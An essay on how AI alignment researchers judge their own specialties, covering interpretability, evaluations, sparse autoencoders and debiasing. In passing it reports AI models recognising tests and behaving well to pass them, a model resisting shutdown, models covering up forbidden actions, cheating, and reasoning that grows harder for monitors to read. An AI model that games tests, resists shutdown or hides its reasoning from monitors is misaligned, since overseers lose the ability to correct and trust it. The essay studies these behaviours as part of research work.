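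People whose views can't be explained by a stalled programme at MIRI have since come to share some of the pessimism. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead has acknowledged that the company has no clear way to align superintelligent systems. Neither view implies that technical research is hopeless, though, and Christiano's call for a pause assumes that alignment can improve during one.

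MIRI's move also suggests a bias that theorists and empirical researchers may have shared. The LessWrong user robo (2024), in *robo's Shortform*, argued that from 2013 to 2023 technical people tried to work out how to stop others building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. In robo's account, they thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. MIRI's surprise at the public's reaction fits this. Comparing the two groups wouldn't have revealed a mistake that both were making, as with the urologists and radiation oncologists. Alexander now thinks people have overcorrected, and that newcomers don't realise anyone ever took seriously the plan of doing alignment research at the companies.

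### When both sides can accuse

Suppose a funder treats an empirical researcher's opinion as 4 to 1 evidence that empirical work matters more, and a theorist's opinion as 4 to 1 evidence that theory does. The two cancel out. If the funder then hears each side accuse the other of motivated reasoning, finds both accusations plausible and cuts each figure to 2 to 1, they still cancel out. An accusation changes the balance only if it shows that one side is more biased than the other. If the funder discounts only the theorist's opinion, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of empirical work, even though the theorist's critics have said nothing about alignment.

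Neither accusation comes with evidence that would distinguish motivated reasoning from sound judgment. Wentworth predicts that Carol will always have a reason for working on her problem, but she would also have one if she had thought it through and was right. A theorist who says that alignment is nearly hopeless may be saving face or may have understood the problem. Wentworth's post openly assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, and refers readers who disagree to arguments he and Soares have made elsewhere. If those arguments fail, Carol has not made the mistake that he attributes to her flinch.

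Accusations of motivated reasoning give a funder a reason to rely less on what either side says about its own importance and more on arguments the funder can check. Neither side's motives affect whether 1,000 passed tests can rule out a rare failure, or whether an exact theory of agency would apply to the systems that companies are building.

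## Interpretability researchers and evaluators revising their claims

Funders can check some of the claims that interpretability researchers make about their field, and a few researchers have checked their own. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted a list of about twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. These included auditing a model for deception before its release, predicting what later systems will do, and giving regulators a standard to enforce.

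The following year Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked these reasons in a post called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He argued that nobody was close to being able to audit a model for deception, that a simpler method would usually work better, and that the research might help companies build more capable models. He still found the research commendable, but thought too many newcomers were choosing it.

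### Twenty reasons for the same work

A long list of justifications isn't necessarily a sign of motivated reasoning, because a general-purpose tool such as a microscope has many uses. Such a list can still look like a warning sign, as with Wentworth's Carol, who has a new reason to continue whenever someone talks her out of the last one.

The length of the list is therefore only weak evidence that interpretability is important. Suppose an important kind of research has an 80% chance of getting a list like Nanda's, and a merely fascinating kind has a 60% chance because its fans are good at inventing reasons for it. Someone who was 50% sure that interpretability is important should move to 57% on seeing the list.

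How much the reasons depend on one another matters more. If each of twenty routes has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if they all require researchers to understand large models well, and there is a 30% chance of that, the figure drops to 26%. Many of Nanda's routes share this requirement, as do some that Amodei added in 2025, such as blocking every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) and making AI safe enough for uses where a few mistakes would be very harmful.

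Segerie's point about simpler methods concerns which tool is best. Interpretability could be second best for all twenty purposes and still deserve funding, since one research programme would serve them all. But someone who claims that interpretability matters most because it catches deception has to show that it catches deception better than the alternatives do.

Nanda also published his reasons together, before most of the results came in, so readers can check which ones held up. They can't do this with someone like Carol, who produces each reason when she needs it.

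### How a sparse autoencoder works

Much of the field's hope rested on sparse autoencoders, the technique that found the 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each layer of a model represents the word being processed as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called activations. The model seems to have more concepts than numbers and to pack several concepts into each number, which researchers call superposition.

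A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the strength of entry i is

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

and the autoencoder's reconstruction of the list is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here eᵢ is the pattern that entry i detects, dᵢ is the pattern it adds to x̂, and b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to bring x̂ close to x while keeping nearly every fᵢ at zero. Ideally, each entry then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Dallas or Texas.

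nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes the "dream scenario" of replacing each component of a model with entries like these, so that a black box becomes a set of readable parts. In nuppal's attempt on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, one kind of replacement part uses about 10 to 20 entries per word or word fragment.

### Why better scores taught the team little

Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how many entries they used at once and how far the reconstruction was from the original. Allowing more entries reduces this error, so they considered a design better if it had less error with the same number of entries.

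Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recounts that the team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which it had hoped would make any activation readable. The team found designs that improved the scores, but it now thinks that its first six months of work after Anthropic popularised the method taught it little about whether that hope was realistic. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

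Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had pointed out that the usual scores made sparse autoencoders look better than they were. When researchers replaced the activations passed to a model's later layers with a reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time, the model usually got much worse at predicting text. By Bushnaq's estimate, it did about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

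An autoencoder can score highly and still make a model much worse. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the autoencoder in place, and rises to 10 if researchers blank out the layer. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.3) / (10 − 2), or 96%, of what the layer contributes. But if training the model with a tenth of the computing power would also raise its error to 2.3, the missing 4% is equivalent to losing nine tenths of the computing power used in training.

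Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do properly, and that people didn't know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders. He guessed they could be useful anyway. So Nanda, who led the team, knew in 2024 that the scores were hard to interpret. That may not have been enough to change the team's plans, because a steadily improving score feels like progress, and nobody could point to a result that the method had failed to deliver.

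### Tasks that a method can fail

The team learned more when it applied sparse autoencoders to practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but Google DeepMind reported that this was mostly false. One study did find that probes built from interpretable features were better at detecting personal information, though they did worse than ordinary probes when the data were only in English. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

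Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers used them to discover that models internally mark which people and places they can recall facts about, and to help extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method. It gave the work a lower priority because it judged that the benefits didn't justify the field's investment. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Both teams could be right, because the first was judging the marginal value of more work on them.

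Google DeepMind's team now tries to check nearly all its work against proxy tasks. Success on these measurable tasks should indicate progress toward a goal that researchers can't yet test directly, usually because it concerns future models. The team judges a proxy task by whether succeeding at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Reducing reconstruction error didn't meet this criterion because the team couldn't name a goal that lower error would show progress toward.

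The team also wants researchers to confirm their insights with results that aren't stated purely in interpretability terms. Showing that a change inside the model makes it blackmail people more often is stronger evidence than saying that a dictionary entry appears to represent the idea of being tested. Evaluators and theorists can judge the blackmail result without accepting anything about dictionaries, and other researchers can compete to produce the same effect with different methods. Specialists who use only their own measure of progress don't face this competition.

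Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" will do well on a test full of such admissions but miss lies the model doesn't announce. In the hidden-goal experiment, the investigators' documents included some of the suspicious ones behind the goal, so a clever text search could partly solve the task. A team that chooses its own proxy tasks can also choose ones that suit its skills. It can still fail at them, as happened with the probes, where the team learned more from failing than from a year of improving scores.

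### A model that recognised the test

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When it ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team then compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to an idea, in this case the idea of being tested. After they subtracted this vector, Google DeepMind reports, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

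The day after the post appeared, Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this case as one that had influenced him, though the post itself says that the team's view rests on many projects. The case is an appealing example because sparse autoencoders, after years of work, did no better than one pair of prompts, even though in 2024 the team would have predicted that they would make this kind of steering easier.

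The 8% is less certain than the 0%. The vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team raises this possibility but doubts it. Lindsey's team had tried several vectors, and some stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Researchers who keep trying vectors until misbehaviour appears will tend to overestimate how common it is, and Google DeepMind's post warns against choosing a vector this way. The team also considers current alignment tests highly contrived, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

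Even so, the original 0% was clearly misleading, and looking inside the model helped show why. Steering required skill in working with a model's internals, but little of the understanding of them that the old programme had promised.

### Skills that turn out to suit many problems

MIRI dropped its technical work but kept its belief that alignment is extremely hard. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, lowered its opinion of its original goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, but concluded that people trained to pursue it have skills that suit many other important problems.

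This looks like suspicious convergence again. The team adopted a new standard, progress on problems that matter for making very capable AI go well, and found that interpretability researchers were well placed by that standard too. It also widened its definition of its work from studying models' internals in order to understand them to any work that either uses internals or aims at understanding. The old definition covered one of the four combinations of those criteria and the new one covers three, all but standard machine learning, so successes are much easier to find.

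The evidence is strongest for the narrowest skill, working with internals. The steering result is an example, and so are probes that cheaply monitor a model for misuse. The other skills are harder to credit to interpretability in particular. Google DeepMind describes an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. Once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.)

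This investigation didn't require looking inside Gemini, so an evaluator could have done it too. The team still deserves credit for trying the easy method first, especially as it admits to a strong bias toward "fancy" techniques. It attributes such work partly to a scientific mindset, meaning testing several explanations and trying to disprove them, and concedes that this is hardly unique to interpretability. If the team defines its members' skills more broadly, those skills will suit more problems, but there will also be less reason to think that other researchers lack them.

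Two things make the claim less suspicious. First, the team mostly claims a comparative advantage, which people in every specialty can have at once, rather than claiming that interpretability matters most. It tells readers to check whether a project suits their skills and perhaps to do something else if it doesn't. Second, when it made the claim, the team also admitted that its earlier work had gone badly, though admitting past bias doesn't prove that someone has got rid of it.

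The team also claims that one more interpretability researcher would do more good on practical problems than on reverse-engineering. That claim depends on how many people already do each. The team says it is pretty hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded, but it is more confident that most people in the field prefer work driven by curiosity, because they enjoy it.

A cynic could say the team needs to prove its usefulness to Google. The team replies that it has a lot of freedom, and that people outside the AI companies had already argued for much the same approach. Those outsiders can't have been trying to please Google, so their agreement is some evidence that the arguments have merit, though not of why the team finally accepted them.

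### Too late, or too soon

A long-standing sceptic commented under Google DeepMind's post that the disappointment was "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of safety problems for this reason, and blamed a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah, who pioneered much of the field. The comment drew so much disagreement that the sceptic asked people to mark what they objected to.

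The omission in 2021 means that this isn't only hindsight. But most ambitious research programmes disappoint, so someone who doubted all of them would usually be right. It is more useful to ask whether the sceptic's reasons predicted which things would fail. Someone who said that dictionaries would be good for discovery but bad for robust probes would deserve more credit than someone who expected the whole programme to come to nothing, which it didn't.

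Another commenter thought the team was giving up too soon, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter thought much of AI safety had stopped trying to understand intelligence, and said that from the outside everyone seemed to have given up. Someone who works on such approaches replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that work such as monitoring models' reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe.

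The Newton argument has a selection effect of its own, because we remember the curious people whose work succeeded. A third commenter added that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. The first commenter answered that AI researchers in the early decades were trying to understand cognition, and set this aside when they started chasing measurable results. Both sides told a version of the history of science that suits the research they favour, and neither gave figures for how often each kind of work succeeds.

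The team's members think some of the field should do basic research, though they disagree about how much, and they don't claim that complete understanding is impossible. They mainly object to researchers working for years without checking their progress. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and suggest at most one extension if researchers haven't found a proxy task by then.

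Lindsey's team shows that a looser approach can work. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored without a clear aim for a month or two before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They then asked whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to trick. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind's team thinks this approach works for people with excellent research taste and early access to new models, and that most readers have neither. That may be correct, but most researchers who favour following their curiosity probably believe they have excellent taste.

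New evidence has also reopened the question of whether neural networks can be fully understood. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, who argues that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons after all. In an audit of one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

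If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a problem that hardly existed, and the old goal may be much easier than Google DeepMind's team thought, since superposition was among the obstacles the team listed. Cammarata worked on the research that helped make superposition a central idea, so he is revising a claim of his own. But the revision makes his specialty look more promising, and Africa calls its most optimistic version highly speculative. Money is also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. None of this affects whether the neurons are clean, which other researchers can check by auditing other models.

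### Anthropic's team a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Its main aim was once to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

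The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they didn't reach their conclusions independently. Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's post, and the post used his work as its main example.

Google DeepMind's team stressed its disappointment with the old approach, while Lindsey starts with new demands on interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey thinks these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking", and calls this a natural question for interpretability. That judgment might reflect the bias Kaplan described, in which people see problems as suited to the tools they already use. The Gemini investigation also shows that reading what a model writes can be enough.

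Reading a model's written reasoning may not remain enough, though. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning silently, reading their text will be a weaker alternative to interpretability. This is a better argument for interpretability than the claim that its researchers have a useful mindset, because it identifies when interpretability should work better than other methods. Researchers could test it by comparing monitors that read a model's text with monitors that read its activations, across several generations of models. If the activation monitors don't gain an advantage as models write down less of their reasoning, Lindsey's argument fails.

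The argument also assumes that interpretability tools are reliable. Anthropic, for instance, has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Such a translation could be fluent but wrong, and a reader who already expects to find deception may be easily persuaded by it. Like any other method, it would need to be tested on a proxy task, such as recovering a hidden goal that the investigators don't know.

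### The evaluators' case

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, and researchers in both specialties can cite this in support of their own work. Interpretability researchers can say that they fixed evaluations that had broken, while evaluators can say that the field badly needs better evaluations.

Apollo Research argued in the same way when it called for a science of evaluations, treating the immaturity of current tests as a reason to work on them. Specialists in any field could use their own methods' failures to argue for more work on those methods, but Apollo Research was right that companies already relied on such tests. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues also ranked work on dangerous capabilities near the top, though they were mostly rating their own fields.

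METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been open about what its tests leave out. One aim listed in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) is to better understand how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world. An evaluator who wanted only to promote evaluation might have treated this relationship as already understood.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Testers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, gives a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly but also getting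 harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is that longer tasks take more human time to measure. Timing three people on each of 100 one-hour tasks takes 300 hours of skilled work. If the tasks take eight hours each, it takes 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon on METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, so tests that keep up with the models need about eight times as much human time as the previous year's.

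Much important work also has no answer to check. Newsroom America describes two attempts by METR to measure judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is complicated because evaluators were judging whether AI can do part of their own job. It would be most convincing if some of the designs came from people and the scorers didn't know which.

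Outsiders also can't always see the evidence behind an evaluator's claims. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. More test tasks wouldn't have helped outsiders check the conclusions.

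### More evaluation, or less reliance on it

Evaluators can treat the growing difficulty of testing models as a reason to hire more evaluators. They can argue that models are improving quickly, that the old tests no longer distinguish between them, and that nobody can make sensible rules without knowing what models can do. Critics can use the evaluators' admission that tests are falling behind to argue that safety shouldn't depend on them.

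Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Its test flags 90% of dangerous models and no harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%. If models outgrow the test and it flags only half of the dangerous ones, a pass leaves an 11% chance of danger (0.1 / 0.9). The company should then rely on a pass much less than it used to, however good its evaluators are.

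Whether the company should also spend more on evaluation depends on how much the money would improve detection. If another year of work would bring the detection rate back to 80%, a pass would leave a risk of about 5%, and the work might be well worth the money. If it would raise the rate only to 55%, the risk would still be about 10%, and the company should probably spend the money on containing the model instead. As measurement gets harder, new tests become more necessary but also harder to build, so we can't tell from the difficulty alone whether the marginal value of evaluation has gone up or down.

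*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small gain in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. A model that goes from never making scientific breakthroughs to making one in every hundred attempts gains only one percentage point, but could transform the world. So a company can still use tests to compare a new model with an old one, but it has weaker grounds for saying that the new one is only slightly more dangerous.

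If an evaluator answers every failure of a test by asking for more tests, no result could count against their position. When METR assessed GPT-5, it relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist and an automated review of the model's reasoning as well as tests, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. But it works only while a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and Lindsey's evidence suggests that this is becoming less true. If it stops being true, METR may need methods that look inside models, and an evaluator would then have good grounds for telling a funder that interpretability deserves the next grant.

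## How to tell a rationalization from a real advantage

A researcher who works on evaluations is easy to believe when advising a funder to back interpretability, because the advice goes against the interests of their own field. Most specialists recommend their own work, and they sound much the same whether they are rationalizing or drawing on something they have learned. Experiments can partly distinguish rationalization from real knowledge, but nobody seems to have tried this on alignment researchers.

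### A message that carries no information

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans questions with numerical answers that partisans would like to be high or low. For example, Thaler told them the US murder and manslaughter rate before Barack Obama became president (54 per million) and asked what it was at the end of his presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low.

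Participants first gave a median guess, a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A computer then randomly picked one of two sources: True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants saw the source's message without being told which source it came from. The message said either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. They then estimated the probability that the source was True News, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

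A Bayesian should learn nothing about the source from the message. Suppose her median guess is 50 and the message says that the answer is greater. She thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true, and only True News would send it if it were true, and only Fake News if it were false. If she started out thinking the two sources equally likely, the probability that she is reading True News is (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), which is still 50%. It would also be 50% if the message had said "less". In most studies, an unmotivated Bayesian with suitable priors could behave just like a motivated reasoner. Thaler ruled out that explanation by building each message around the participant's own guess.

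The 897 participants who preferred one party to the other gave messages favouring their party about a 62% chance of being True News, and messages against it about 53%. The gap was 9.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6, and was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. Ratings for messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Participants were also more willing to believe that they had outscored more of the others than they had guessed. This is the closest the experiment comes to specialists judging their own work.

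Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the same wording as before and 3.5 points on the other political questions, so its size depends a lot on the questions.

In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner multiplies the odds that a message is true by e^(φd), where d is how much more they would like it to be true than false and φ is how easily their wishes sway them. The original 9-point gap corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 when the message is welcome and dividing them by 1.2 when it isn't. The experiment measures only the product φd, so it can't show whether a group is easily swayed or just cares strongly about the answer.

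Another possible explanation is that people answered to support their party instead of saying what they believed. But then their first guesses should already have favoured it, and when Thaler let half of them guess again, they were still more likely to follow a message that suited their party. People might also have guessed carelessly at first, then thought harder when the message appeared and reached the more partisan view they had held all along. Thaler found that they spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8), which counts slightly against this.

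An alignment version would need numerical questions whose answers researchers in a specialty would like to be high or low. One question could ask what percentage of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when researchers train it again from a different random start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for safety, lists the fact that these features can change as a problem with sparse autoencoders. Interpretability researchers would presumably like the percentage to be high. A second question could ask how often a certain model remarked during a safety test that someone was testing it. Evaluators would like this number to be low, while interpretability researchers might not mind a high one, since it would make their tools more necessary. Both groups would answer both questions.

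The answers would have to be unpublished, because anyone who knew them could tell which source was lying. They would also have to matter to how researchers see themselves. In a companion paper, *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning …* (2020), Thaler used a similar design on topics where people's self-image wasn't at stake, and found a negligible effect. Questions about whether sparse autoencoders work might therefore reveal much more motivated reasoning than questions about whether AI will turn out well for humanity.

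Judging by the spread of answers in the original experiment, testing about 30 researchers from one specialty, with ten questions each, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap. Detecting a 3.5-point gap would take nearly 200 researchers, which may be more than some specialties have. The test couldn't show whether a particular researcher is biased, because the gap calculated from one person's ten answers would have a margin of error of more than 30 points. It could measure bias about facts that feed into a ranking of specialties, but not about the ranking itself, because nobody knows the correct ranking to compare people's guesses with.

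### Signs in a group

Without an experiment, we can still look for patterns in what groups of specialists know, where they go and how they came to their views.

If insiders know more, they should beat outsiders on related questions with checkable answers. Interpretability researchers and evaluators could both forecast whether a certain method will find hidden goals in the next generation of models, or what most alignment researchers will think of the method in two years. If the interpretability researchers are more accurate, they probably do know something, but if they are only more confident, that looks more like bias. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was mostly wrong in one such prediction, about how well its probes would handle unfamiliar data. That error would be more informative if we knew what evaluators would have predicted.

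This sign can mislead because insiders will do best on questions close to their daily work, where they get quick feedback, and that skill may not extend to judging what matters most. Insiders also help form the opinion they are forecasting. If the leading interpretability researchers predict that their field will adopt a method, and then adopt it themselves, the correct prediction shows their influence rather than their foresight. Questions about marginal value would be better. For example, both groups could predict whether a new ten-person project will meet its goals within two years, before it starts.

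Another sign is which way able people move between fields. If good researchers who know both fields tend to leave interpretability for evaluations, and few go the other way, that is some evidence against interpretability researchers' claims that their own field matters more. The comparison should use the share of each field that leaves, since the fields may differ in size. If interpretability has 300 people, evaluations has 100, and 15 move in each direction, then 5% of interpretability researchers have left, compared with 15% of evaluators.

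People also move for salaries, visas and friends, or because a topic is fashionable. Transformer reports that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, which shows that many people want to do safety research, but most applicants haven't done much of it yet. Moves by experienced people are more informative, though the best judges may not be among those who move. Because of the pivot penalty, the most skilled researchers often have the most to lose by leaving, so some of them may stay in a field they no longer think is the best one. One could survey them on whether they would choose the same field if they were starting again.

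Whether people learned about a specialty before or after they began to worry about an AI catastrophe may also predict how important they think it is. Suppose that, among people who have both learned interpretability and come to worry about a catastrophe, 80% of those who learned interpretability first think it is the best way to prevent one, but only 40% of those who worried first think so. If both groups have seen the same evidence, the order shouldn't matter, so at least one group is probably biased. The comparison doesn't show which, because those who worried first may have picked up a low opinion of interpretability from whoever got them worried.

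A survey of current interpretability researchers could easily miss this pattern. Those who worried about catastrophe before joining the field mostly chose it because they thought it would help, so nearly all of them will rate it highly, and the enthusiasm of those who started worrying later won't stand out. The survey needs to include people who learned some interpretability and then went into other work. It should also use dated records, such as old job applications and blog posts, because a specialist may sincerely remember having been convinced before joining the field when it happened afterwards.

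### Questions for one person

A researcher can't tell from group patterns whether they are rationalizing. They can ask themselves some awkward questions, though each can lead to the wrong conclusion.

One test is whether researchers would advise an untrained newcomer to enter their specialty. The newcomer doesn't have the researcher's skills, so those skills can't be the reason for saying yes. An interpretability researcher who would send the newcomer to evaluations probably stays in interpretability because of comparative advantage, not because it matters most. People may also judge more accurately when they think about someone else. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that people are less prone to underestimate how long a task will take (the planning fallacy) when the task is another person's.

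The newcomer test works badly for anyone who benefits from a particular answer. The head of an interpretability lab who needs students has a motive to recommend interpretability to newcomers as well as to funders, so their "no" is stronger evidence than their "yes". It may help to imagine that the newcomer would join a rival lab or is the researcher's own child.

A researcher can also check whether their ranking of specialties changed when the facts about AI did. Suppose a theorist expected very capable systems in about 2060 and now expects them within three years. The theorist used to rank theory first because there was plenty of time to do things properly, and still ranks it first because there is now no time for less fundamental work. Each argument could be right, but it is suspicious that such a large change in the forecast did not change the ranking.

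A researcher who thinks every recent development has strengthened the case for their specialty should ask how likely that was. If five developments were each as likely to weaken the case as to strengthen it, the chance that all five would strengthen it was only 1 in 32. The real chance is higher if the developments have a common cause, such as faster progress in AI. This test can go wrong, since a researcher may be right to keep the same ranking of specialties if the surprises cancelled out or one specialty was far ahead to begin with. Someone whose ranking changes every year may just be following fashion. A fairer test is to write down which specialties each development ought to have helped, have someone from another field do the same, and compare the two lists.

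Researchers can make it harder to invent excuses later by naming in advance a result that would make them leave their specialty. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks do something similar for a method, and a researcher could apply the idea to a career. Suppose an interpretability researcher is 80% sure that catching deceptive models will require looking inside them. They decide to count it as evidence against this view if, over the next two generations of models, monitors that read activations do no better than monitors that read text. They give this result a 20% chance if they are right about interpretability and an 80% chance if they are wrong. If they see this result, their confidence should drop to 50%, since (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. Whether 50% is low enough to leave depends on what they could do elsewhere, so they should also decide in advance how far their confidence must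 fall before they leave.

A researcher who promises to leave a specialty if a named result occurs risks little unless that result has a reasonable chance of happening. A determined researcher can also find fault with the experiment afterward. Sometimes the fault is real, as it was in the 1954 study of stomach ulcers. A researcher who had promised to give up if that study found nothing would have dropped the right idea. So the promise should specify how to check that the experiment worked, and it would be sensible to give a copy to someone in a different specialty.

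The last question is whether informed outsiders agree with the researcher about the importance of the problem as well as about the researcher's skill. Colleagues often tell someone that they are very good at interpretability, and it is easy to hear this as agreement that interpretability matters. The researcher can separate the two by asking an outsider how good they are at interpretability, and then which problem should get the next grant. If the outsider praises their skill but would fund evaluations, the answers support a comparative advantage in interpretability, but not the claim that interpretability matters most.

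Outsiders have their own specialties to defend and may not know what recent work has achieved. They may also dislike the people more than the work. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that the suspicion was like what one feels towards someone recruiting for a religion. Outsiders' agreement can also mislead if they went through the same training programme as the researcher. It is best to choose which outsiders to ask before knowing what they think.

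### Considering the opposite

Resolving to be more objective doesn't seem to help much when someone does badly on these questions. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as they could. This fits Taber and Lodge's finding that students told to be even-handed mostly weren't.

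Checking for a rationalization takes little effort. When a probe fails to detect deception and an interpretability researcher starts looking for a flaw in the experiment, they can ask whether they would have looked for the same flaw if the probe had succeeded. They could also write out the strongest argument that another specialty matters more than theirs before judging it.

It is less clear that considering the opposite makes people more accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways it might change their judgments. People may average their first view with the alternative, or feel less certain and move toward the middle. Either would make a researcher who is 80% sure that interpretability matters most less confident, which would help if the evidence supports only 55% confidence and hurt if it supports 80%.

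Considering the opposite can also have only a small effect. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a high figure that tended to inflate their ratings of a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered their average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but made no clear difference to their service ratings. The differences on cost and future use are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is an easier standard to meet.

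Another remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand what each result would mean. The evidence for it is mostly examples. Kahneman and Klein started with opposite opinions of expert intuition and came to agree on when it deserves trust. The AI experts and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament on existential risks argued for months and hardly changed their minds, though they were arguing about the year 2100 and had no experiment to run. Perhaps opponents do better when they can find something out together. But people who volunteer for such projects are probably more open-minded than average, so their success may not generalize to other people.

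An interpretability researcher and an evaluator could test whether either specialty has a real advantage by asking a third party to train hidden goals into twenty models. Both would get the same budget and time to find the goals, and they would agree in writing beforehand how large a difference should change their minds. They would then know which methods find more hidden goals for the same money and time, at least in models like these. They might still disagree about whether hidden goals are the main danger.

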